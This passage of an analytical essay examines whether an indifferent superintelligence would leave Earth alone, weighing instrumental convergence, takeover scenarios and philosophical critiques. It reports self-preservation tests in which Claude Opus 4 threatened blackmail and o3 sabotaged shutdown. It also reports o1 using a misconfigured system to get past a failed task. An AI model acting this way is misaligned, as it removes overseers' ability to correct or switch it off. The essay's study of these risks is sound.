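### Other departures, and what a story can show

Other novels remove superhuman minds from the scene without Zones. In *Marooned in Realtime*, which was Yudkowsky's example of leakage, almost all of humanity has vanished from Earth. A few people who were in suspended time return to an empty planet and cannot be sure whether the others became something greater or were wiped out. If they became something greater, the minds that left were human, so the story gives little reason to think that a machine would leave its makers behind.

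In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, according to the *SF Encyclopedia*, any species that doesn't destroy itself seems destined eventually to "Sublime", leaving matter behind altogether. Vinge instead protects people by making most of the galaxy useless to superhuman minds. Neither author has to make the powerful kind to protect the weak, because the powerful do not want what the weak depend on.

A novel can show that a picture is coherent, meaning that its parts could all be true together, but even that takes work. In the notes to Chapter 7, Vinge asks whether he has made it plausible that the Zones affect both intelligence and faster-than-light travel, and a consultant answers "Not really, so far". Another note concerns a possible inconsistency. Human brains work in the Slow Zone, so machines as intelligent as humans ought to be possible there too. Vinge's tentative answer is that building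 one from scratch would take longer than civilisations there usually last.

A fictional future can be coherent but unlikely, and novelists have reasons to choose unlikely ones. The *SF Encyclopedia* observes that Pham has to lose his direct connection with Old One before he can be a believable human character. Stories for human readers usually need people who are alive and whose choices matter. Novels in which superhuman minds leave people alone would therefore be common even if that outcome were very improbable.

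## The argument that it would go elsewhere or want different things

In Vinge's novels, the Powers mostly leave people alone because they live far away and have little use for anything people own. Several writers expect real machines to do the same on a planet without Zones. Their argument needs four premises:

1. What the machine wants is more plentiful away from Earth, or is something people have no use for.
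2. Leaving is cheap for the machine.
3. Nothing dangerous stays behind.
4. The machine does no serious damage as it departs or after it has gone.

If all four were true, even a machine that cared nothing for people would leave them unharmed, because it would use nothing they need. Three would not be enough, since a machine with somewhere better to go could still ruin people by taking over their power stations to build its rockets.

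### Versions of the argument

In his contribution to the 1998 symposium, Michael Nielsen argued that an AI might have little reason to compete with people even if it did not go elsewhere. He defined a Dominant AI as one that seizes control of every area in which people regard their own dominance as important. He thought a Limited AI was also possible, which would dominate some niche that people barely occupy. He argued that very intelligent beings may have neither the inclination nor the capacity to run other people's lives, citing the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for President. Humans and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means.

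Neither example is as reassuring as it looks. Feynman had no political ambitions, but he worked on the atomic bomb. Bacteria do well beside people partly because they live in places that people cannot reach or would not want to sterilise, such as the human gut, and partly because some can double their numbers in twenty minutes. People kill them in enormous numbers wherever they are a nuisance, and humans could not replace losses on that scale.

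Zeljko Svedic, a Croatian entrepreneur whose company tests programming skills, argued in a 2015 blog post that a superintelligence would leave. Most conflicts between species are over resources, Svedic wrote, and a superintelligence would need different resources than humans do. Polar cold is good for cooling, a vacuum for making electronics, and strong, constant sunlight for solar panels. The machine could therefore settle in deserts, the ocean depths or deep space, and a journey of a few hundred years to another star would not bother something that lived forever.

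The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped develop the methods behind modern speech recognition, also expects machines to go where the resources are. In an interview quoted in Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050 says AI expert* (2017), he said machines would have little reason to confine themselves to "our bit of the biosphere". In a 2016 talk covered by Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, he predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050.

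In *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, Kornetzke (2026) asks why a machine able to overpower humanity would take on "8+ billion territorial primates" for a single planet when almost everywhere else it could go is uninhabited. Kornetzke also argues that people who imagine a machine discovering ways to defeat governments should also allow that it might discover new physics, which could give it somewhere else to go.

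The roboticist Hans Moravec expected people to send the machines away. His *The Age of Robots* (1993) imagined robot industries supporting humanity in a long and comfortable retirement, with human voters setting the taxes and the laws built into the machines. People who wanted to enhance themselves beyond fixed limits would have to give up their legal standing as humans and their right to live on Earth, in exchange for enough money to settle in space. Moravec thought superintelligence that grew without restriction would be "too dangerous for Earth". In this version, people's power to make and enforce laws protects them, and the machines' lack of interest in them contributes little.

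### Whether there is more of what it wants elsewhere

Far more solar energy is available in space than on Earth. The Sun shines in all directions, so at Earth's distance, *d*, its light is spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc with an area of π*R*², so it receives a fraction (*R*/2*d*)² of the light. With a radius of 6,370 kilometres and a distance of 149.6 million kilometres, that is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. This fraction still amounts to about 170,000 terawatts, nearly 9,000 times as much power as humanity uses.

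Schmidhuber has used the same comparison. In a talk described in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he pointed out that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and said, "It's not going to stay like that". The Sun also contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, as Jessica Taylor notes in *On Eating the Sun* (2025). A machine that left Earth in search of the richest source of energy and matter would therefore head for the Sun, which people cannot live without.

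Svedic's other examples include deserts, polar regions and ocean depths, but these are all on Earth, where large-scale industry could affect the air and water that people use. Computers are also harder to cool in a vacuum, because there is no air or water to carry the heat away, so a cold river might be a better site for a data centre than space. At 27°C, a perfect radiator sheds about 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre in space would need around two square kilometres of radiating surface.

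How long the abundance would last depends on how fast the machines grew. The Sun's total output is about 2 × 10¹³ times humanity's present energy use, so energy use could double about 44 times before reaching that limit. An economy that doubled its energy use every 30 years would need all of the Sun's light after about 1,300 years, and one that doubled every year would need it after about 44 years. Further growth would have to wait for energy from other stars, which the machines could not reach faster than light.

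Moravec also expected space to fill up. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), he wrote that as robots expanded, less and less of their territory would be undeveloped frontier, and success would depend increasingly on making better use of matter already available. In a 1995 interview for *Superhumanism*, he told the journalist Charles Platt that competing machines would soon use up the local materials and all the available solar energy. According to a summary of the interview, he expected their civilisation eventually to absorb Earth as well. Moravec was cheerful about this because he regarded the machines as humanity's descendants, but his prediction offers little reassurance to people who hope the machines will stay away.

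### Whether it could leave cheaply and without doing damage

Robots do not need air, and their builders can shield them from radiation. Moravec thought that a small "seed colony" could use asteroid ores and sunlight to build everything it needed, including copies of itself. Centauri Dreams, a website about space exploration, describes a similar proposal to start on the Moon and expand to the asteroid belt. If a 100-tonne seed doubled its mass every year, it would convert the whole asteroid belt, roughly 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, in about 54 years.

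The difficult part is making the seed, which would have to reproduce its own processors. Today's processors come from a supply chain that runs through many countries and some of the most complicated factories ever built. Until a machine could make processors in space, leaving Earth would mean leaving its only source of replacement processors. World of Weird Things' *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?* (2015), a response to Svedic, points out that the machine would first need a lot of space and energy, which people control and might not want to give up.

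In the 1998 symposium, Gregory Benford argued that anyone who passed beyond ordinary human view would still have to protect their physical necessities from "outraged humanity", and could command physical power only by dealing with everyone else. Vinge replied that such beings would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on those who stayed behind. Both could be right about different periods. While the machine still relied on human industry, it could not safely ignore people, though they might be glad to help it leave.

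Kornetzke's point about fighting eight billion people also applies mainly to this period. As long as people could still do serious damage, leaving quietly might be safer than a war. A machine that could overpower humanity at little risk would have less reason to avoid a war. New physics might open up other places to go, but it might equally reveal new uses for Earth.

Being able to leave Earth easily also does not mean the machine would abandon it. Atkins compares the machine to a person who wakes up beside an anthill and moves somewhere else. Unlike a person, however, a program can run in the asteroid belt and in Nevada at the same time. Anyone who expects it to leave therefore has to explain why it would not send one copy into space and keep another on Earth.

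### What might stay behind

Vinge raised this objection in his reply to Nielsen. He agreed that humans and superhumans might coexist, and that superhumans might prefer other places, such as the surface of a neutron star, the extremely dense remnant of a large star, because it would allow higher data rates. "Unfortunately," he added, "there might still be second and third rate superhumans stuck in our domains." These machines would still need what Earth has because they couldn't make the journey, and even a third-rate one could be as overwhelming to people as a first-rate one.

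Even if every existing machine left, people could build another. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), imagines that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody. OpenAI would call that a failure and build a new one. If each new machine had a 90% chance of leaving harmlessly, independently of the others, there would be only a 12% chance that the first twenty all did. Machines built in similar ways might behave alike, which could make the odds better or worse depending on what they did. But the makers would also try to build one that stays, since a product that leaves earns them nothing.

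Schmidhuber's own view of how AI will spread makes it hard to believe that every machine would leave Earth. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says that once someone publishes workable code for a self-improving AI, many users will give it many different goals, which will often partly conflict with human ones. Some of those goals would presumably concern things on Earth. A machine that had left could stop people from building dangerous successors, but then it would still be intervening in human affairs.

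Yudkowsky also argues that companies will not settle for easygoing machines, because persistence is part of what makes an AI useful. His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text, but the software had failed to start. o1 scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system and used it to start a new copy of the software with a command that printed the answer. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence on an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that a machine would want all the resources it could get, since o1 had a definite goal and stopped once it had reached it.

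### The price of Earth's sunlight

Suppose the machines did move into space and began to surround the Sun with solar collectors, forming what is known as a Dyson sphere. Collectors closer to the Sun than Earth is would block Earth's sunlight unless they left a gap for it. Their waste heat would still reach the planet as infrared radiation, but crops cannot grow on infrared alone. Collectors beyond Earth's orbit would not block the light, but they might overheat the planet by radiating heat at it from all sides.

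Some people who want AI development to go faster argue that a superintelligence would not bother to take Earth's sunlight because it is such a small share of the sun's output. Yudkowsky replies that the same share of luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who would like it, though he could easily afford to. Likewise, a superintelligence that could easily spare Earth's sunlight would still have to want to.

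He had given Svedic a similar answer in 2015, using Bostrom's example of a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine would turn Earth into paperclips no matter how many it had made elsewhere, unless doing so put other paperclips at risk.

The comparison with Arnault is imperfect, because he does not steal $77 from strangers either. But laws, his reputation and perhaps his conscience give him reasons not to, and a machine that was indifferent to people and had nothing to fear from them might have no such reasons. Yudkowsky uses the comparison only to show that even a small loss counts as a loss.

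Whether Earth's sunlight would matter to the machine depends on its goals. Let *u*(*S*) be the value it gets from using all of the Sun's energy, *S*, and let *f* be the fraction that reaches Earth. If the machine already uses the rest, it gains *u*(*S*) − *u*(*S* − *fS*) by taking Earth's light too. It will do so if this gain outweighs the downsides, which include the resources needed to build the collectors, the risk of retaliation and any harm to people, if it values them.

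A machine that wants exactly a thousand paperclips gains nothing from Earth's light once it has made them, so it has no reason to take it. A machine would also leave the light alone if people could damage equipment worth more than the light, or if it cared about them even slightly, since it would give up so little by sparing them. But a machine that always wants more paperclips gains a tiny amount from the light. Without a reason to leave it, the machine will take a billionth of the Sun's output as readily as half of it, so the small size of Earth's share matters only when the machine has such a reason.

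A goal that looks limited may also lead a machine to use ever more resources. A machine that wanted to be as certain as possible that it had a thousand paperclips could use any amount of energy to recount and guard them. Yudkowsky adds that if training gave a machine a hundred goals, it would keep seeking energy if even one of them could always use a little more. And a lazy machine might decide that the easiest way to get its work done was to build a successor that was not lazy. These arguments show that a goal has to be limited in every respect, including how sure the machine wants to be and what it is willing to build, but they do not show that such a goal would be impossible to design.

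Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025) quotes two proposals from Smith, an economics writer, for making conflict less likely. One is to speed up space development, so that people and machines compete less for resources. That would make it easier for a machine to leave, but would not give one that always wanted more any reason to spare Earth. The other is to let a fairly intelligent AI alter its own goals, so that it could become a "harmless stoner" with no need for anything in the outside world. This does address the machine's goals, but it might still want to protect itself from being switched off, and its owners would probably replace it with one that worked.

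The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is also a minimum. Because the Sun is much wider than Earth, collectors halfway between the two would need a gap about half the Sun's width to leave the whole Sun visible from Earth. That gap would let out 5.5 millionths of the Sun's light, about 12,000 times as much as Earth receives. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be nearly a million dollars. Other collectors farther out could catch most of the excess, but somebody would have to build them, and the gap would have to follow Earth around its orbit.

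Keeping only the people alive would take much less energy. Yudkowsky puts a human body's power consumption at 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A machine would therefore not need a large solar system to keep people alive, and the solar system's size would not give it a reason to do so if it did not already want to.

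### How it would look from outside

A machine might also withdraw without going anywhere. World of Weird Things' *when machines won't need us anymore* (2025) suggests that the most likely outcome is an AI that decides it is incompatible with people and retreats into a virtual universe of its own making. What people would notice depends on whether the machine needed more and more matter to run its universe. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) works out this distinction in some detail.

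Hutter, a computer scientist, imagines a society of software minds ("insiders") watched by ordinary humans ("outsiders"). In an inward explosion, the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers, until they reach the limits of physics. At first the outsiders can record the process and study it in slow motion, though they fall steadily further behind. The insiders may feed them information as fast as a human brain can absorb it. Eventually the recording equipment can no longer keep up, and communication becomes impossible. The outsiders can then measure only coarse properties such as heat, and they see the process as an interesting physical phenomenon, like a black hole viewed from a safe distance.

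Hutter supports this with a result from information theory. The insiders would have good reasons to compress their data by replacing every pattern with a shorter description. Perfectly compressed data has no patterns left, so nobody can distinguish it from random noise. As a society became more intelligent, it might therefore look more and more like noise to outsiders.

In an outward explosion, the insiders turn more and more matter into computers of fixed efficiency. The outsiders soon have to compete with them for resources, and probably lose. They can flee for a while, but the expansion may eventually approach the speed of light, making escape impossible. Hutter expects this to end or "convert" the outsiders' existence. He notes that computing is currently growing both outward and inward, since people are building more computers as well as faster ones.

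The retreat into a virtual universe is safe for people only if it is an inward explosion, in which the insiders do not keep taking more hardware. Hutter doubts that anything would stop them from wanting more if many of them were competing. Those that aimed to acquire resources would tend to gain more and make more copies of themselves, until most of the society shared that aim, whatever its founders had wanted. The argument does not apply to a single mind, or to a society regulated strictly enough to suppress such competition, and Hutter allows that either could be more peaceful. A lone machine with limited goals could stay inside its virtual universe indefinitely.

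People might be able to tell early on whether an intelligence explosion was turning inward or expanding, even if they understood nothing of what was happening inside it. Compression can hide what a computation means, but the computer still uses power and gives off heat. A machine that had turned inward would use about the same amount of power each year, while one that was expanding would keep building power plants.

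## The argument that indifference would itself be dangerous

Several writers on AI have concluded that an indifferent superintelligence would be dangerous because it would have no reason to leave people what they need. A machine that kept building power plants, for example, could ruin people without taking any interest in them. In the best-known version of the argument, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* that the AI neither hates people nor loves them, but that they are made of "atoms which it can use for something else".

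The line comes from a scenario in which an AI that thinks a million times faster than people takes about a week to acquire molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom. It could then rearrange all the matter in the solar system, and people would survive only if it chose the new arrangement with them in mind. In an exchange published by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), Yudkowsky later argued that leaving people alive has an opportunity cost, the value of whatever the machine could have made from the same atoms.

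In the same year as Yudkowsky's chapter, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including a drive to acquire more resources. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His example in a conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot built to play chess. It would resist being switched off, because then it could play no more chess. It would also break into other computers to copy itself, and try to steal resources. Omohundro compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", although nobody had given it any goal except chess.

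Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because those goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People rarely have a drive to fill in their tax returns, he pointed out, but do it to stay out of trouble. He concluded that even a machine whose only final goal was to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats. Humans might be threats, he added in a footnote, and "they certainly constitute physical resources".

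Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a truly indifferent AI would not leave people alone. It would burn living things for energy, take the Sun's light, and get rid of people before they built a second superintelligence. To the objection that humans keep plenty of animals alive, he replied that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that those that remain exist because some people like horses. Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to a wider public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, describes the most likely result of a rush to build such machines as an AI that consumes the Earth for resources "in pursuit of some end".

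People outside MIRI have made this argument too. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the more likely danger was a machine that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing another goal (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

### The steps of the argument

Put together, these writings give the following case against the no-harm claim:

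1. The machine's final goal is open-ended, so more resources would always help at least a little.
2. Matter and energy are useful for almost any such goal.
3. The matter and energy on Earth are the nearest.
4. The machine is able to take them.
5. Nothing in its goals weighs against taking them.

The last premise requires slightly more than indifference. A machine with no final goal concerning humans might still leave a city's power supply alone because it needed the people there to repair its computers.

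Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model to check that the conclusion follows. They were partly answering the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, and an agent chooses actions in each. An outcome's value is the sum of the values the agent gives to each region's final state. The agent is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally.

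They then prove that an agent's indifference to a region does not lead it to leave that region alone. Suppose the agent can act in such a region and get back more resources than it put in. If the surplus lets it achieve more elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal strategy includes taking resources from that region. This holds even if another region has more resources, because the agent can take from both. To show that the agent would leave people alone, one has to show that taking their resources uses up more than it yields.

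In a toy model of this argument, each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in every region except the one where people live, which it is indifferent to. It can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. If the human region has ten bits and another region has ten 0s, the agent destroys the humans' bits and uses the energy to turn the 0s into 1s. An agent that also wants 1s in the human region still sets the bits there to 1 or destroys them, regardless of what pattern the inhabitants preferred.

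The proof depends on simplifying assumptions. The agent always finds the best possible plan, which no real machine could do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their result does not show that every powerful AI would be dangerous. Their model also lets regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources, so it leaves out the harm people could suffer from side effects such as smoke drifting in from another region.

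### Side effects of industry

Damage to the climate from rapid industrialisation may be the most important way indifference could harm people, and this argument leaves it out. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, replied to Soares that this danger was more plausible and much more important than a sphere of solar collectors around the Sun.

Waste heat shows how quickly this could happen. Nearly all the energy people or machines use ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (TW), while Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight, so people now add about 1/6,000 as much heat as sunlight does. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in about six years and 10% in about nine.

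A planet warms until it radiates as much energy as it receives. Its radiation rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so its temperature rises with the fourth root of the energy flow. If waste heat equals a fraction *x* of absorbed sunlight, and Earth's average surface temperature starts at 288 kelvins (15°C), the new temperature is 288 × (1 + *x*)^(1/4) kelvins.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Years if energy use doubles every year | Years if it grows by 3% a year | Eventual warming |
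|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 139 | 0.7°C |
| 10% | 9 | 216 | 7°C |
| 100% | 13 | 294 | 54°C |

This calculation assumes that the energy is new to Earth, for example from nuclear fusion or from collectors in space that beam it down. It also assumes that the heat spreads evenly over the planet, that the oceans have had time to warm, and that the atmosphere and the surface's reflectivity stay the same. The oceans would delay the warming by some years, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and water.

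A comparison with carbon dioxide suggests that the simple formula underestimates the warming. One per cent of absorbed sunlight is about 2.4 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds nearly 4 watts, and climate scientists' central estimate is that this warms the planet by about 3°C once water vapour, ice and clouds have responded. At that rate, 1% would cause nearly 2°C of warming rather than 0.7°C, and 10% would cause 18°C, though the calculation becomes unreliable for changes so large.

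The growth rate matters far more than these corrections. At 3% a year, people would have more than a century to react. Yearly doubling is an assumption about what self-reproducing factories could do, and no large industry has sustained it at anything near this scale. But if a machine's operations grew that fast, their effect would go from barely noticeable to disastrous in three or four years.

The machine would eventually have its own reasons to stop heating Earth, since computers need cooling. But many chips can run at 70°C, the average surface temperature in the table's last row, and people and their crops would have died long before Earth got that hot. The machine could also shade Earth to keep it cool, or move its factories into space, if it had a reason to.

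Using sunlight that already reaches the ground would avoid most of the extra heat, but it would require land. If the ground receives an average of 180 watts per square metre and panels convert a fifth of that, producing 1,200 TW would take about 33 million square kilometres, more than a fifth of the world's land. Two more doublings would require nearly all of it.

### Direct use of what people need

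A machine that takes land for solar panels does so because it needs the land, not as a side effect of doing something else. Amadori and colleagues quote *The Compendium*, by the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy and others, which suggests that machines might also seize the electricity grid and level cities to make room for data centres, using the rubble as building material.

Yudkowsky's line about atoms suggests that an AI might use human bodies themselves as a resource, but they contain little energy. If each holds roughly 500 megajoules of chemical energy, all of them together hold about as much as Earth absorbs from the Sun in 33 seconds. Living things as a whole hold more, though still not much compared with sunlight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the energy in plants and other living matter at around 100 million joules per square metre of land, and the sunlight falling on it at around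 10 million joules a day. Burning all living matter would therefore provide a one-time supply of energy equal to about ten days of sunlight. A solar panel with an efficiency of 20% would collect as much from the same area in under two months and could keep producing energy after that.

Soares argues that a fully indifferent machine would take this energy anyway, because the energy only has to be worth the effort of collecting it. A head start of a few days might let its space probes reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried those galaxies out of range. His conclusion follows from his assumptions, but it depends on very small gains. The argument is much stronger for land, water, minerals and sunlight, which a growing industry would need in bulk and which people cannot live without.

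### Removing people who could interfere

People might also matter to the machine because, as Soares points out, a humanity that had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be able to threaten the first. He thinks it would be easier to kill everyone than to secure every piece of infrastructure against an unknown rival, or to watch clever people who were trying to escape surveillance.

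Killing people to prevent them from building a rival is the one route to harm that a machine could take even if it needed nothing from Earth. The machine would be indifferent to them in the strict sense, but it would have had to study them closely enough to see them as a danger. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly treats people's power to override a machine's decisions as a disadvantage to the machine, whatever its final goals.

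However, the machine would have easier options than wiping out humanity. Destroying the few factories that make advanced chips would set back any attempt to build a rival by years. One commenter under Soares's post argued that assigning several superintelligent guards to every person would take little energy compared with keeping that person alive. Even at a kilowatt of computing per person, guarding eight billion people would take 8 TW, less than half the power humanity uses now. People would survive, but they would live under permanent surveillance and without advanced computers, so they would not be left alone. Soares accepts that people confined to a low level of technology would still be alive, but he considers that outcome unlikely.

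Christiano doubts that a very powerful machine would need to kill anyone for its own security. He estimates that even a moderately advanced machine civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to far below one in a billion. He is more worried about weaker machines, which might threaten people to make them back down, or find that killing them was the only reliable way to win. If he is right, this danger is greatest while the gap between machines and people is still fairly small. The ant comparison leaves out this period because it assumes an enormous gap.

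He also expects rivalry between machines to be more dangerous than a single machine's demand for resources. A united machine society would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days to keep Earth habitable, but one side in a war could lose everything to a faster opponent by waiting that long. Christiano considered such rivalry the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares expects one machine to gain a decisive advantage so quickly that there would be no long war over resources.

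### Where the disputants part ways

People who argue about these risks rarely disagree over whether human extinction would be bad. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's technology and science podcast. On existential risk, they compared every optimistic line of reasoning with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and looked for the disagreements that would remain if all the others were settled. About 40% of these were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values.

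Twelve speakers described a superintelligence pursuing goals that had no place for humans, which was the most common pessimistic mechanism. Some optimists answered that AI is designed rather than evolved, so it lacks the drives that would lead it to do harm. Podcast guests are an odd sample of experts, and language models sorted the arguments, although two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. The pattern nevertheless matches the published debate. Instrumental convergence is meant to explain how a machine could behave as if it had such drives even though nobody gave it them, and critics say the explanation proves less than its supporters think.

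### Goals that can be finished

One objection to the first premise is that many goals can be completed. Bostrom, like Yudkowsky, replies that even a machine asked for 32 paperclips might keep using resources to check its work. But Bostrom says this holds only if the machine has nothing better to do and gives up nothing it values by using the extra resources.

Even a tiny penalty for each check can make the machine stop checking. Suppose success is worth 1 to the machine, each check cuts its remaining doubt to a hundredth, and each check carries a penalty of one billionth. If it begins with a 1% doubt, it will stop after four checks. The doubt is then one in ten billion, so the penalty for a fifth check would exceed any possible gain. An engineer would only need to make the machine slightly reluctant to use up resources, not make it love people.

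It is hard to make sure that the reluctance also covers any other machines the machine builds. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe two ways to avoid the danger, which are to give the machine limited goals of this kind or to give it the right goals about people. They say that nobody yet knows how to do either reliably. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that a superintelligence would very probably be goal-oriented, but its goals could still be limited, as a chess program's goal is achieved at checkmate. The first premise is therefore a prediction about what people will build rather than a law about intelligent minds. It is a reasonable worry when companies want machines that keep finding ways to do more.

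### The philosophers' criticisms

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested instrumental convergence by imagining an agent whose desires are chosen at random. Gallow found that such an agent, if rational, tends to leave less to chance and to preserve its own desires. But Gallow did not find good reason to think it more likely than not to choose to survive, become more intelligent or acquire resources.

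Gallow's result is a serious problem for anyone who thought the thesis followed from rationality alone. It is less damaging to the argument about Earth's resources, which does not cover every possible desire. An agent with random desires could just as easily want less energy as more. But an agent that wants as many paperclips, proofs or digits of pi as possible has a use for energy, and Gallow's result is little help in estimating how often engineers will build machines with such goals. *The Veto Variable* tries to avoid the problem by deriving an incentive without assuming any distribution of goals, but concedes to Gallow that an incentive of unknown size is not a prediction.

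Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he argues that the claim may not help much with prediction, because one cannot always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. A rich landowner, for example, may be better placed to do some things and a popular general others. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since someone who controls everything can do whatever the landowner or the general could. The machine in the ant comparison is supposed to be that powerful, so Tarsney's doubts apply least to it.

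Thorstad (2026) makes the most direct objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates three claims that people tend to treat as one: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Anyone who argues that the usefulness of power would lead to catastrophe has to show that a machine would care so little about the consequences that it would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power.

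Thorstad doubts that ordinary mistakes in training would produce such a machine. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would have the wrong goals but would not be dangerous. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused on the grounds that this would cause needless harm. Thorstad argues that although simple programs have learned absurd goals from badly chosen rewards, a system trained on much of human knowledge is less likely to misunderstand its instructions in this way.

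A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what it would do. Amadori and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 read emails indicating that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair. In another test, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. These tests show that a system able to explain right and wrong can still act badly to keep itself running. They don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because experimenters constructed the situations.

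Thorstad's objection is strong against the claim that superintelligence will probably be catastrophic, but it doesn't support the ant comparison. He wouldn't rob the bank because he has final goals concerning other people, which an indifferent machine would lack. Someone who expects the machine to be indifferent therefore can't expect such goals to restrain it.

### Whether Earth is worth the trouble

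Some readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book object that leaving things as they are is usually easier than taking them apart, and that a machine far beyond human intelligence would have better things to do. For the planet as a whole, they would be right today. Pulling all of Earth's material apart against its gravity would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules, or some 400 billion years of humanity's current energy use. But a machine that had surrounded the Sun with collectors could supply that much energy in about a week if it wasted none. Bostrom argues more generally that as technology improves, resources become easier to acquire, so even marginal ones become worth having.

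Other places would still be easier to mine. Dismantling Earth would take about eight times as much energy per kilogram as dismantling Mercury, and asteroids would take even less than Mercury. A sensible machine might therefore leave most of Earth until late. This would give people time, but no permanent protection if the machine's goal is open-ended. The machine could also kill people without dismantling the planet. They live on a thin layer of soil and water, which mines, factories and solar panels could ruin while leaving the other 99.9% of Earth untouched.

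Even a machine that planned to do most of its work in space would probably have to expand its industry on Earth first. That would make the early years especially dangerous for humans if the machine could take control of what it needed.

In 2008, Yudkowsky described one way a superintelligence might take control, by developing nanotechnology within a week, though he presented this only as a scenario he had thought of. It depends on physical processes working on the first few attempts, which more thinking cannot guarantee. But control could also pass to machines more slowly. Amadori and colleagues describe how companies and armies might hand over more and more decisions to machines because rivals that did so were faster. They quote the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who expects people to lose control irrecoverably within one to five years but thinks extinction would take ten to twenty. In the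 interval, people might keep working and voting much as before, while machines they could no longer switch off made decisions such as where to build power stations.

If all five premises hold, even a tiny gain is enough reason for a superintelligence to kill humanity, as with Earth's share of the sunlight. Christiano estimates that killing humanity would add between a billionth and a trillionth to the resources a superintelligence could get anyway, and argues that even slight concern for people would outweigh that gain. Soares answered that his post was about a machine with no concern for people at all.

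## Whether people would be useful to it as workers or trading partners

A superintelligence with no concern for people might still keep them alive because it benefited from their work or trade. Similarly, an employer who doesn't care about a cleaner may still pay them on time because the office needs cleaning. How well people fared would depend on what else the superintelligence could do with them and their land.

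### Comparative advantage

The usual argument that people would always have something to offer relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The principle is associated with the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo.

In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs only 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. But the AI gives up four hamburgers for every video it makes, and the person gives up only one. Both gain if the person makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers. The person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

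People and an AI can both gain from trade however far ahead the AI is, as long as they give up different amounts of one product to make the other. But *Comparative Advantage and AI* points out that the theorem of comparative advantage assumes each party could leave the other alone. The theorem shows that trading is at least as good as leaving the other party alone, but not that it is better than killing them and taking their property.

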